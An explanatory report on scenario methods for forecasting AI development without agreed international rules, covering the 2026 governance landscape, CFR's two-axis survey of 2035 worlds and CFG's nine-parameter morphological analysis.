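# Scenario forecasting of AI development without agreed international rules

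## What scenarios are and which international rules on AI exist

Scenario forecasting of AI development means working out, by a stated method, how artificial intelligence and the politics around it could unfold over the coming years. Much of this work examines what could happen if states never agree on binding common rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Some researchers, think tanks and risk consultancies write sets of imagined futures, while others publish yearly rankings of the world's most serious dangers, in which AI now regularly appears.

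The term "scenario forecasting" is slightly misleading, because a scenario is different from a forecast, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will judge it by the wrong standard.

### Scenario, forecast and risk list

A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go. Scenarios usually come in sets, without probabilities. A forecast gives the probability of a statement about the future that can later be checked. A risk list is a ranked set of dangers that a survey body or consultancy publishes each year.

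A scenario writer might assume that the United States and China reach a binding agreement on AI by the end of 2030, then ask what else would have to be true. For example, an AI system might shut down a large port in 2028, with neither government able to tell whether it was an accident or an attack. Alarmed, both governments agree to a treaty with inspections of data centres. A companion scenario might keep the incident but have each side blame the other. If 2030 passes with no treaty, the treaty scenario has not failed, because its writer never predicted one. A critic can still fault it for incoherence, for instance if inspectors enter military sites that neither government has any reason to open.

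Before estimating the probability of a binding agreement, a forecaster has to decide whether "binding" requires ratification and whether a deal limited to nuclear command systems would count. Suppose the forecaster then says 5 per cent (an invented figure). The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no agreement, the score is 0.05² = 0.0025. If there is one, the score is (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025. Another forecaster who said 30 per cent would score 0.09 or 0.49. A single question is weak evidence of skill because events with a 5 per cent chance should still happen one time in twenty, so it takes many questions to distinguish judgement from luck.

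The agreement does not fit naturally on a risk list because it is not a danger. Its absence can be listed, much as Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, ranked "Ungoverned AI" fourth for 2024. Such an entry covers only the coming year, so it leaves out the 2030 date. It is also ranked against wars, elections and debt crises, so a fall of four places the next January could mean that the danger shrank or only that other dangers grew.

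Published work often falls between these types. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by McGuire, Duffy and other fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, includes the judgement that large-scale binding agreements on AI governance were "unlikely in 2026". As of early December that looks correct, but "unlikely" could mean 10 per cent or 40, so nobody can score its accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), deliberately combines the types. It draws on scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its summary describes three paths for AI progress up to 2030 as plausible: a slowdown or plateau, the current pace, or a dramatic acceleration. These are scenarios because the summary gives no probabilities for them.

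### Where the method comes from

Herman Kahn, a physicist, developed the scenario method in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. Strategists there had to plan for nuclear war with no past nuclear wars to learn from, so Kahn wrote out imaginary crises move by move, including what one side does, what the other side sees, and where somebody could still stop. He took the word "scenario" from the film business. *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener after leaving RAND, gives the purpose of scenarios as focusing attention on "causal processes and decision-points". Kahn cared much less about whether a particular scenario would come true than about getting officials to think through outcomes they preferred to avoid, including what a government would do on the day after a nuclear exchange.

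In the early 1970s, managers at the oil company Shell relied on projections in which oil demand and supply both rose smoothly. In 1972, Pierre Wack, a French planner at Shell, and his team showed them that the producing countries would soon have little reason to keep raising output, and that business as usual would require several very unlikely developments at once. The oil shock followed in October 1973. In two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack distinguished developments that are already settled but whose effects have yet to arrive from those that are uncertain. He held that a scenario succeeds only when it changes how managers see the world, and therefore the decisions they make. The Shell story made the method famous, but it is weak evidence that scenarios work in general, because it is a single success, chosen afterwards and told largely by the people involved.

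### Three meanings of "no agreed rules"

Scenarios about AI without common rules start from a vaguely defined condition, a difficulty that Kahn and Wack did not have. Writers use phrases such as "ungoverned AI" for a world with no rules at all, a world of conflicting national rules, and a world where common rules exist but nobody enforces them.

These scenarios differ in what happens if, for example, a company releases an untested model that is very good at hacking banks. If there are no rules anywhere, the company answers only to its customers. Under fragmented governance, major countries apply their own competing AI rules and no common rule is enforced, so one government could fine the company, another could welcome it, and a third could object to the disclosures that the first demands. If common rules exist only on paper, all governments agree that someone has broken a commitment, but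 none of them acts.

Companies and states face different incentives in each of these worlds. Under fragmented governance, a strict regulator with a large market can still influence products sold elsewhere, because a company may find it cheaper to build one compliant product than two versions. McGuire and colleagues, however, compare permissive governments to offshore financial centres, which attracted capital through light regulation, and suggest that investment in autonomous AI systems could move the same way. Where common rules exist but are not enforced, the main problem is verification, since a state that complies bears the burden without being able to see whether its rival does the same. Drafting more rules would do almost nothing to solve that problem, though it would help in a world without rules. A scenario that starts from "no treaty" without saying which of these worlds it means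 leaves its most important assumption unspecified.

### What exists in December 2026

At the end of 2026, the world is closest to fragmented governance, with limited common commitments that nobody can enforce. No treaty on frontier AI binds both the United States and China.

The European Union has the strongest enforceable rules. Its AI Act applies in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%", The Next Web, August 2026). China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI explicitly for the first time. McGuire and colleagues describe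 it as emphasising central state oversight rather than transparency towards individuals. According to the same collection, the United States has a patchwork of state rules, such as an Illinois requirement that employers disclose decisions driven by AI.

The main US federal instrument on AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and a group of companies signed on 29 September 2026. No other country is a party to it. "What's In A Name?" (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026).

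An international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day. It requires parties that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Parties report to a joint conference, which cannot impose fines. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention therefore does little to address the rivalry that most scenarios focus on.

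The United Nations has focused on shared evidence. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July. It counts dozens of governance instruments already in use and finds them fragmented, concentrated among a few corporations and seldom tested for whether they work. It also gives reason to doubt that a rule signed by all 193 member states would settle much, because the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, while most countries lack the expertise even to assess a frontier model. All 193 states met in Geneva this summer for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance,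 according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China, meanwhile, continued to build up a World AI Cooperation Organization of its own design.

Governments also do not fully agree on the evidence about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the advisory panel for its 2026 edition had nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States declined to back this edition, though it had backed the 2025 one. The refusal was the government's alone, as the report lists writers from Stanford and MIT and reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because the report recommends no policies, the United States was declining to endorse a shared account of the facts, which would have committed it to much less than a shared rule.

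Weapons are the one area where states have begun to draft international rules on AI. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text. The Science Diplomat reported that month in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" that the conference did not decide whether the text will be binding. Both the United States and Russia have resisted a binding version.

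### The arrangement between Washington and Beijing

Agreements between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, probably matter more to the scenarios than all of the above. In September 2026, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, though their officials had already met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists, as item seven of eight, a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

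The channel resembles the Cold War hotline but has gaps that the hotline did not. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) immediately noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, the public documents still did not specify who would staff it or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, which the channel is meant to prevent.

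The two governments also describe the talks differently. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to cover the sharing of testing methods. He also wanted them to cover checks on advanced systems before release. China's summary mentions neither topic. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, gives a more favorable reading in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). He thinks the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make stability outlast the good relations between two leaders.

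Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring to both "any military decisions" and only "major military actions" in the same sentence, which leaves it unclear whether the agreement covers many drone strikes. Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found a week after the Shenzhen meeting that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. For now, it is one of the common rules that nobody enforces. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

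### Constraint without a treaty

Domestic law still binds AI developers wherever they have staff, assets or customers, so a scenario is wrong to treat the lack of a treaty as a lack of all restraint. For example, the EU can fine developers, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large ones to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, when someone sues and a court may order the company to pay. It does not require a law written for AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward under ordinary law. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful in advance, but it weakens as the possible harm grows, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns. It is also of little use against a developer in a country whose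 courts will not cooperate.

Export controls restrain rivals rather than the state that imposes them. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, a second-tier product. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department tightened access further in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, including access to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. McGuire and colleagues credit the controls with helping American firms gain a seven-month lead at the start of the year. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, because China is trying to build its own chips. Such controls affect who can build frontier AI and how soon, but they do not make anyone build it more carefully. A restricted country may even build it less carefully if it feels that it has to catch up.

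Company policy is the loosest constraint on AI developers, but for some dangers it is also the most specific. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. No treaty required these safeguards, and in most countries no law stops a company from rewriting its framework when a competitor pulls ahead, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into legal duties.

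## Scenarios built on two axes

The most common way to build a set of scenarios is to choose two uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and describe one world for each of the four combinations. Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) call this the standard approach in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, although they would like to replace it. The method suits AI development without common rules because whether such rules emerge can serve as one axis, so the writer only has to find a second.

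### From a list of drivers to four worlds

The UK Government's *Futures Toolkit*, a manual for civil servants, breaks the method into workshop exercises. A group first lists drivers, or forces that could change the policy area. Each driver should have a direction, so "Sustained economic growth in China" is better than "The Economy". The group then places the drivers on a chart of importance against certainty. An important driver with a fairly certain outcome needs action now, but it does not distinguish between futures because it appears in all of them. The group therefore builds its scenarios from drivers that are both important and uncertain, and it should have at least ten of these.

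Next, participants turn each of these drivers into a line between two opposite outcomes and sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social. In a companion worksheet, the UK Government's *Scenarios* (2024), everyone votes for the most important line in each category, and the two winners become the axes. Participants spend about 15 minutes on each quadrant, describing how work, politics and international relations would differ from today. They finish by naming the four worlds, and somebody later writes them up as narratives.

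The two axes should be independent. If one largely determines the other, some of the four worlds are very unlikely. Roth and colleagues quote a test of independence from a 2011 textbook by Wright and Cairns. If the team finds any of the four combinations implausible, the factors are not independent, and the team should merge them into one and choose a new second factor.

An implausible quadrant shows that the two axes depend on each other, but axes can also be linked when all four quadrants are plausible. The worksheet's sample grid crosses a short or long pandemic with international collaboration or nationalism. These axes are linked, because countries that share vaccines and data would probably shorten a pandemic. All four combinations are still imaginable, since a virus could fade quickly while governments quarrel. UNDP, the UN's development agency, sets a stricter standard by asking,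 in its own guide, for two drivers that do not overlap "in scope or effects".

### CFR's four worlds for 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) has applied the method directly to AI governance. In July 2026, Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published a survey about the year 2035 with two CFR colleagues. One axis is capability, which is concentrated if two or three actors can build frontier AI and diffused if dozens can. The other is governance. It is coherent if all major countries follow common rules with enforcement, and fragmented if each runs its own competing framework. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, names the four combinations:

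| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| **Diffused capability** | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

As of early December 2026, CFR does not seem to have published a full narrative of any of these worlds since the survey. The definitions still allow some inferences, for instance about countries without their own frontier developer, like Brazil.

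In Contested Hegemony, Brazil would depend on two or three suppliers whose governments apply rival rules, and no common rule would prevent those governments from cutting off its access. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes such a cutoff. The AI company Anthropic had announced that it would give governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. In June 2026, less than two weeks after the announcement, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, though it later relented.

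In the Fragmented Multipolarity scenario, Brazil would be free of this dependence because it could buy from many developers or build frontier models itself. But Brazil would also face dozens of developers, any of which could release something dangerous or move to a more permissive country if its government objected.

Regulated Bipolarity has few developers and enforced limits, much like Cold War arms control. Brazil would gain some protection from reckless releases but would probably have little say in the rules. Under Inclusive Governance, it might have its own frontier developer, subject to the same checks as everyone else's. Verification would be hardest here because the number of sites to inspect grows with the number of developers.

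The scenario names could have affected the answers, because CFR showed respondents the names when asking them to rank the four worlds from most stabilising to most destabilising. "Inclusive Governance" sounds much more attractive than "Contested Hegemony", and the UK worksheet warns against giving a positive name to the scenario one prefers.

CFR also departed from the workshop procedure by fixing the axes, capability and governance, before it consulted the experts. The experts placed the world on those axes, so their answers are good evidence of where they think it is heading, but almost no evidence of whether these are the two uncertainties that matter most.

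### Who answered, and what their scores mean

CFR collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Of these, 237 covered every section and 119 only the first two, on the axes and on events that might shift them. CFR recruited respondents by email from its individual and corporate members and from the members of the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes. CFR describes the results as expert expectations and does not claim that they represent a wider population.

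About 230 people gave personal details. Of these, 84 per cent were based in North America and 3 per cent, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. Forty-one per cent were aged 65 or over, and 1 per cent were under 35. On a five-point scale of expertise, 73 per cent rated themselves in the top two levels for international relations, but 39 per cent did so for technical developments in AI.

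CFR's survey mostly records what the American foreign policy community expects. Hardly anyone who answered it lives in China or India, which is a real limitation when judging whether all major countries will accept common rules. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* draws on a more international group. The 447 respondents to its late 2025 survey were citizens of 72 countries, and about half were Americans.

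Respondents moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show where on each axis they expected the world to be. A governance score of 32 is therefore a position between fragmentation and coherence, not a 32 per cent chance of common rules, so nobody can use it to calculate a Brier score in 2035. CFR separately asked how likely a binding treaty with verification or enforcement was by 2035, but the answers ranged from "very unlikely" to "very likely" without numbers. The World Economic Forum's annual risk survey also collects ratings rather than probabilities.

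### Agreement on governance, two camps on capability

Most respondents expect governance to stay fragmented. On the published scale, where 100 means fully coherent, the mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80 per cent gave a score below 50, and 52 per cent gave one below 30. (The slider ran the other way, with 100 for full fragmentation, and CFR reversed it for publication.)

On capability, 46 per cent of respondents expect concentration and 54 per cent expect diffusion. Their answers form two clusters, one towards each end of the scale, with only 10 per cent between 40 and 60. An average would hide this split. If half of a group answered 20 and the other half 80, the mean would be 50, which suggests that the group expects a moderate number of frontier developers, though nobody in it does. The mean summarises the governance answers better because most of them lie in one broad cluster.

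In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal attribute the two clusters to incompatible views of the technology. Some respondents probably expect scaling laws to hold, meaning that models will keep improving reliably as their size, training data and computing power grow. Frontier AI would then remain too expensive for all but a few. Others expect new algorithms or chips to make it cheap. This reading is plausible, but CFR did not ask respondents about scaling laws.

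The full report mentions another possibility, that respondents understood diffusion differently, and the wording makes this likely. "Actors" could mean states or companies, so two countries with four leading companies each could count as two actors or eight. Later in the questionnaire, CFR describes five or more actors at or near the frontier as "genuine multipolarity", but on the slider only "dozens" counts as wide distribution. Two people who expect the same six frontier developers could easily choose positions on different sides of the midpoint.

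The split also differs by age. Sixty-one per cent of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 53 per cent of the 64 aged 50 to 64 and only 32 per cent of the 95 aged 65 or over. The overall majority for diffusion thus comes entirely from the oldest group. If half as many people in that group had answered, with the same views, about 50 per cent of the sample would have expected concentration. The 54 per cent figure for diffusion so deserves little weight, and the finding that respondents fall into two camps is more reliable.

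### How many respondents expect each world

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many respondents placed 2035 in each quadrant. If exactly 80 per cent expected fragmented governance, and answers on one axis were independent of answers on the other, then about 37 per cent chose Contested Hegemony (0.46 × 0.80 = 0.368) and about 43 per cent chose Fragmented Multipolarity (0.54 × 0.80 = 0.432). Both shares are this report's calculations, not CFR figures.

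The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Without it, the share for Contested Hegemony could be anywhere from 26 to 46 per cent. It is 46 per cent if everyone who expects concentration also expects fragmentation, and 26 per cent if the entire 20 per cent who expect coherent governance also expect concentration. The ranges for the other scenarios can be calculated in the same way.

| World | Share if answers are independent | Share without that assumption |
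|---|---|---|
| Contested Hegemony | 37% | 26–46% |
| Fragmented Multipolarity | 43% | 34–54% |
| Regulated Bipolarity | 9% | 0–20% |
| Inclusive Governance | 11% | 0–20% |

The two fragmented worlds lead in every case, but the totals are not enough to determine which of them is ahead. CFR holds the individual answers and plots them as points on the grid, so it could count them. Even an exact count would give only the share of respondents who expect each world, not the probability of that world.

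### Events that move both axes

CFR's own results give good reason to doubt that the axes are independent. It asked how each of seven events would shift respondents' estimates if it happened within three years. One was the adoption of a binding international treaty or governance framework, which comes close to the definition of coherent governance. More than 70 per cent said that a treaty would make governance more coherent, but 43 per cent also said that it would concentrate capability. Brandt and Segal call the second result surprising and suggest that respondents had nuclear arms control in mind, where a treaty limits how many actors have the technology. On that view, making governance more coherent would itself concentrate capability.

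Other events would shift both axes. More than 70 per cent of respondents said a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 60 per cent said it would concentrate capability. An accident would thus push the world towards Regulated Bipolarity. A conflict between the United States and China would push the world towards Contested Hegemony, since 53 per cent expected such a conflict to concentrate capability and 53 per cent expected it to fragment governance. Protests against AI come closest to affecting only one axis. A plurality of 44 per cent thought protests would make governance more coherent, while 54 per cent expected a minimal effect on capability.

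The shares in the table would change if respondents carried the arms control view into their own forecasts. If three quarters of the people who expect coherent governance also expected concentration, Regulated Bipolarity would rise from 9 to 15 per cent and Inclusive Governance would fall from 11 to 5, while Contested Hegemony would drop to 31 per cent and Fragmented Multipolarity would rise to 49. The 43 per cent figure does not prove that the answers follow this pattern, because someone can believe that a treaty would concentrate capability and still expect no treaty. The figure is stronger evidence against the design of the grid than against the arithmetic.

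A plurality of respondents thought a binding global framework would most likely grow out of a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, though few respondents may have expected a treaty soon. The survey closed three months before the two governments announced their standing dialogue on AI, and that news might have raised some scores had it come earlier. But on the day Xi arrived at the White House, Chris McGuire, who once led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council, still judged a deal "extremely unlikely today" in CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*.

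Under Wright and Cairns's test, linked axes invalidate a scenario matrix only if they make a quadrant implausible. Inclusive Governance is the quadrant most likely to fail, because a treaty that works by limiting the number of developers cannot result in dozens of them. But a treaty could instead set common safety standards, as in civil aviation, which has many airlines. The quadrant is therefore coherent but harder to reach than the others, and the equal size of the four quadrants on the page does not mean they are equally likely.

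Winter-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge the same weakness in their own grid, which crosses the speed of AI progress with what they call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Fast progress with a large gap is "Chokepoint World", and the other three worlds are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". They concede that the variables "are not fully independent", since progress that depends on huge amounts of computing power may be fast and also favour the leading country. They reasonably keep the grid as a guide to the range of possibilities.

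### Worlds that the grid leaves out

If the two axes are linked, some of the quadrants they produce may not be worth including. Roth and colleagues worry more about grids that leave out possible scenarios. They argue that the two ends of an axis should be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility, and that most scenario writers ignore this. One of their examples is a published grid on digital transformation whose policy axis runs from laissez-faire to an active state that builds new systems, which leaves out a centrally planned economy.

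CFR's governance axis has the same gap. Writers use "no agreed rules" to mean competing national rules, no rules at all, or common rules that nobody enforces, and the axis covers only the first. Roth and colleagues propose replacing each axis with two yes-or-no questions. For CFR's governance axis, these could be whether enforced common rules exist and whether major countries run competing frameworks. "No" to both describes a world without rules, and "yes" to both describes a shared minimum with rival national laws on top.

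The shared minimum is not an unusual expectation. At least 28 per cent of CFR's respondents gave governance a score between 30 and 50, which suggests that they expect something in between, but the grid puts them in the same half as people who expect no common rules. Roth and colleagues go too far when they treat sliding scales as a mistake in general, because the strength of enforcement is a matter of degree. The problem here is that the grid cuts the scale in half and gives each half a single name.

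The grid also omits the speed of AI progress. CFR told respondents to treat the frontier as a moving target, so a 2035 with slightly better chatbots and a 2035 with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could fall in the same quadrant. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if scaling laws hold, and that it would transform geopolitics. The method chooses axes for their uncertainty and importance, so the speed of progress is a strong candidate.

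Scenarios can also be built on three axes. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman get eight worlds from three uncertainties about AI, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university. They consider whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on spreading the technology. Each additional two-way uncertainty doubles the number of worlds, so ten would produce 1,024. That is far too many to write up without a way to discard most of them, such as morphological analysis.

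### The case for keeping it simple

Planners use two axes largely because the result is easy to remember. The *Futures Toolkit* says one benefit is a picture of possible futures "that can be explained easily to others". UN Global Pulse's *2x2 Matrix* recommends the method for introducing people to scenario thinking, and Futuribles' *Scenario Building* praises its speed and flexibility. A minister with half an hour can take in CFR's four worlds, but hardly a thousand combinations.

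The simplicity of the axes does not clearly help people to think alike. *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (2006) observed professional futurists at work and found that the axes did not bring different perspectives together, as theorists often suggest they do. Participants in the same projects understood the axes in three ways, as a backbone, a building scaffold or a foundation. In *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014) likewise found that even scenario planners from one school interpret the method in very different ways, and they warn that it is harder to use well than it appears.

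The strongest argument for the grid is that officials can use it to check whether a policy would still work in each quadrant, which the *Futures Toolkit* calls policy stress-testing. For example, US export controls on advanced chips could help to preserve a lead over China in Contested Hegemony. In Fragmented Multipolarity they would be largely redundant, because dozens of actors could already build frontier AI. Under Regulated Bipolarity, Washington would have to fit them into the terms of an agreement, and under Inclusive Governance it might have to drop them. Winter-Levy and his co-authors do a similar exercise for middle powers and conclude that control over a scarce part of the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable where AI most threatens a country's economic and political standing. Such advice does not require exact probabilities or perfectly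 independent axes, but it can fail in a future that the grid leaves out.

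## Scenarios built from many parameters

Morphological analysis lets scenario writers work with far more than two uncertainties. They choose several uncertain features of the future as parameters, list every combination of definite values these can take, and discard the combinations they judge inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Whether there is a treaty on AI can be one parameter, so a reader can set it to "no" and see which futures remain.

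### How the method works

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the approach at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Engineers adopted it, and forecasters and policy analysts later did too, according to Álvarez and Ritchey's *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (2015).

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, explains how a group can reduce a huge number of combinations to a manageable number. Seven parameters with six possible values each give 279,936 combinations, too many to read one by one. The group therefore checks whether each pair of values from different parameters could both be true in the same world. There are only 756 such pairs, and ruling one out removes up to 7,776 combinations. Ritchey puts the typical reduction at 90 or even 99 per cent.

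A group can rule out a pair because it is logically contradictory or very unlikely in practice. Ritchey also allows normative exclusions, which reflect what the group wants from the exercise, but only if the group clearly labels them.

Outsiders can check these judgements if the group publishes them. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible future civilisations on Earth, scores each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and includes the full matrix. The researchers had the language model Claude suggest arguments but decided the scores themselves.

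The pairwise check tests only whether two things can coexist, not whether one causes or precedes the other. In cross-impact balance analysis, a related method that *Polyscene* (2026) credits to Weimer-Jehle, analysts score how each development affects the others and keep only the combinations whose scores are consistent.

### CFG's nine parameters

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). Its team started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. The published tables list only 22. The team then set aside parameters that mainly cause the others, such as a public backlash or a Chinese move against Taiwan, and parameters that mainly follow from them, such as job losses. This left nine, each with a yes-or-no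 definition.

| Parameter | "Yes" means that |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs |
| Automated AI R&D | AI agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed frontier models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
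| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge their work |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
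| Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral AI safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts development above a threshold |

The definition of the agreement excludes a deal between only the United States and China, and any voluntary accord, however many countries join it.

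CFG wanted the nine parameters to be as independent as possible, but some clearly overlap. For example, whether there is a clear front-runner depends largely on how far the Americans are ahead of the Chinese. Such overlap is less of a problem here than in a two-axis grid, because the consistency check is meant to exclude combinations that cannot occur.

### Counting the combinations

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, half of which (256) have no treaty. CFG's methodology page lists four rules for discarding combinations. The names in the table are only for reference.

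| Rule | What it removes | CFG's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment rule | No scalable alignment, no automated AI R&D | Alignment matters less if AI does not speed up its own development |
| Front-runner rule | A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead, no treaty | The first two cannot both be true without a treaty |
| Open-weight rule | Powerful open-weight models, insufficient guardrails | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy |
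| Arms race rule | Escalating rivalry, no automated AI R&D | Governments would not make AI a security priority without rapid gains from automated research |

CFG does not say how many combinations survive, but the number is easy to work out because the rules involve separate groups of parameters:

- Open-weight models and guardrails have four combinations, of which three survive.
- Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry have eight. If research is automated, all four combinations of the other two survive. If it is not, only one does, with alignment solved and no escalating rivalry. That makes five.
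- The front-runner, the US lead and the treaty also have eight, of which seven survive. Three of these have no treaty.
- Useful agents appear in none of the rules, so both values survive.

The total is therefore 3 × 5 × 7 × 2 = 210, and the number without a treaty is 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 90. These counts are not probabilities. Combinations with a treaty outnumber those without by 120 to 90 simply because the front-runner rule applies only when there is no treaty.

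The four rules remove 59 per cent of the combinations, well below Ritchey's typical range. They rule out three of the 144 pairs of values, plus one triplet. CFG may have used other rules that it did not publish. The four published rules allow, for example, a world in which AI agents triple the speed of AI research but cannot manage a five-step office task. Excluding that as well would leave 126 combinations. Also excluding worlds with both a treaty and an escalating state race would then leave 102, though this is more debatable, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while their arms race continued. CFG ended up with about ten storylines, so it must have made most of the selection by judgement.

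### What the rules take for granted

The front-runner rule works only if the front-runner is American. An American company that is a year ahead of everyone cannot also be less than a year ahead of China. But if a Chinese company leads by a year, the best American developer is behind, so it also counts as "less than 1 year ahead". Both parameters are then "yes", and the rule removes this scenario unless there is a treaty. CFG could reply that a narrow US lead implies that the United States is leading. Chinese dominance would then survive the rule, but the narrow-lead parameter would have the same value as it does for a wide American lead, and the nine parameters would not distinguish the two. CFG's explanation of the rule also describes a narrow lead as one of at least a year, the opposite of its definition.

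The open-weight rule does not seem to match its explanation. CFG writes that it left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but to concentrate on misuse and keep the number of scenarios manageable. This is a normative exclusion, and CFG labels it as one, as Ritchey asks. But the published coding removes worlds that combine open-weight models with insufficient guardrails, where misuse is most likely. Both versions remove one combination in four and leave 210, but the 70 remaining combinations with open-weight models all have sufficient guardrails under the coding and insufficient ones under the explanation. The finished scenarios fit the explanation better. In one, a research collective breaks the safeguards of an open-weight model, and hackers then use the uncensored versions for a wave of attacks.

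The alignment rule has a similar problem. It deletes every case in which AI research is not automated and alignment is unsolved. Taken literally, this means that somebody has solved alignment in every remaining world without automated research, yet CFG's two slower scenarios contain no such solution. The team presumably meant to treat "solved" and "unsolved" as the same case in these worlds, which would be reasonable if alignment matters less when AI research is not automated.

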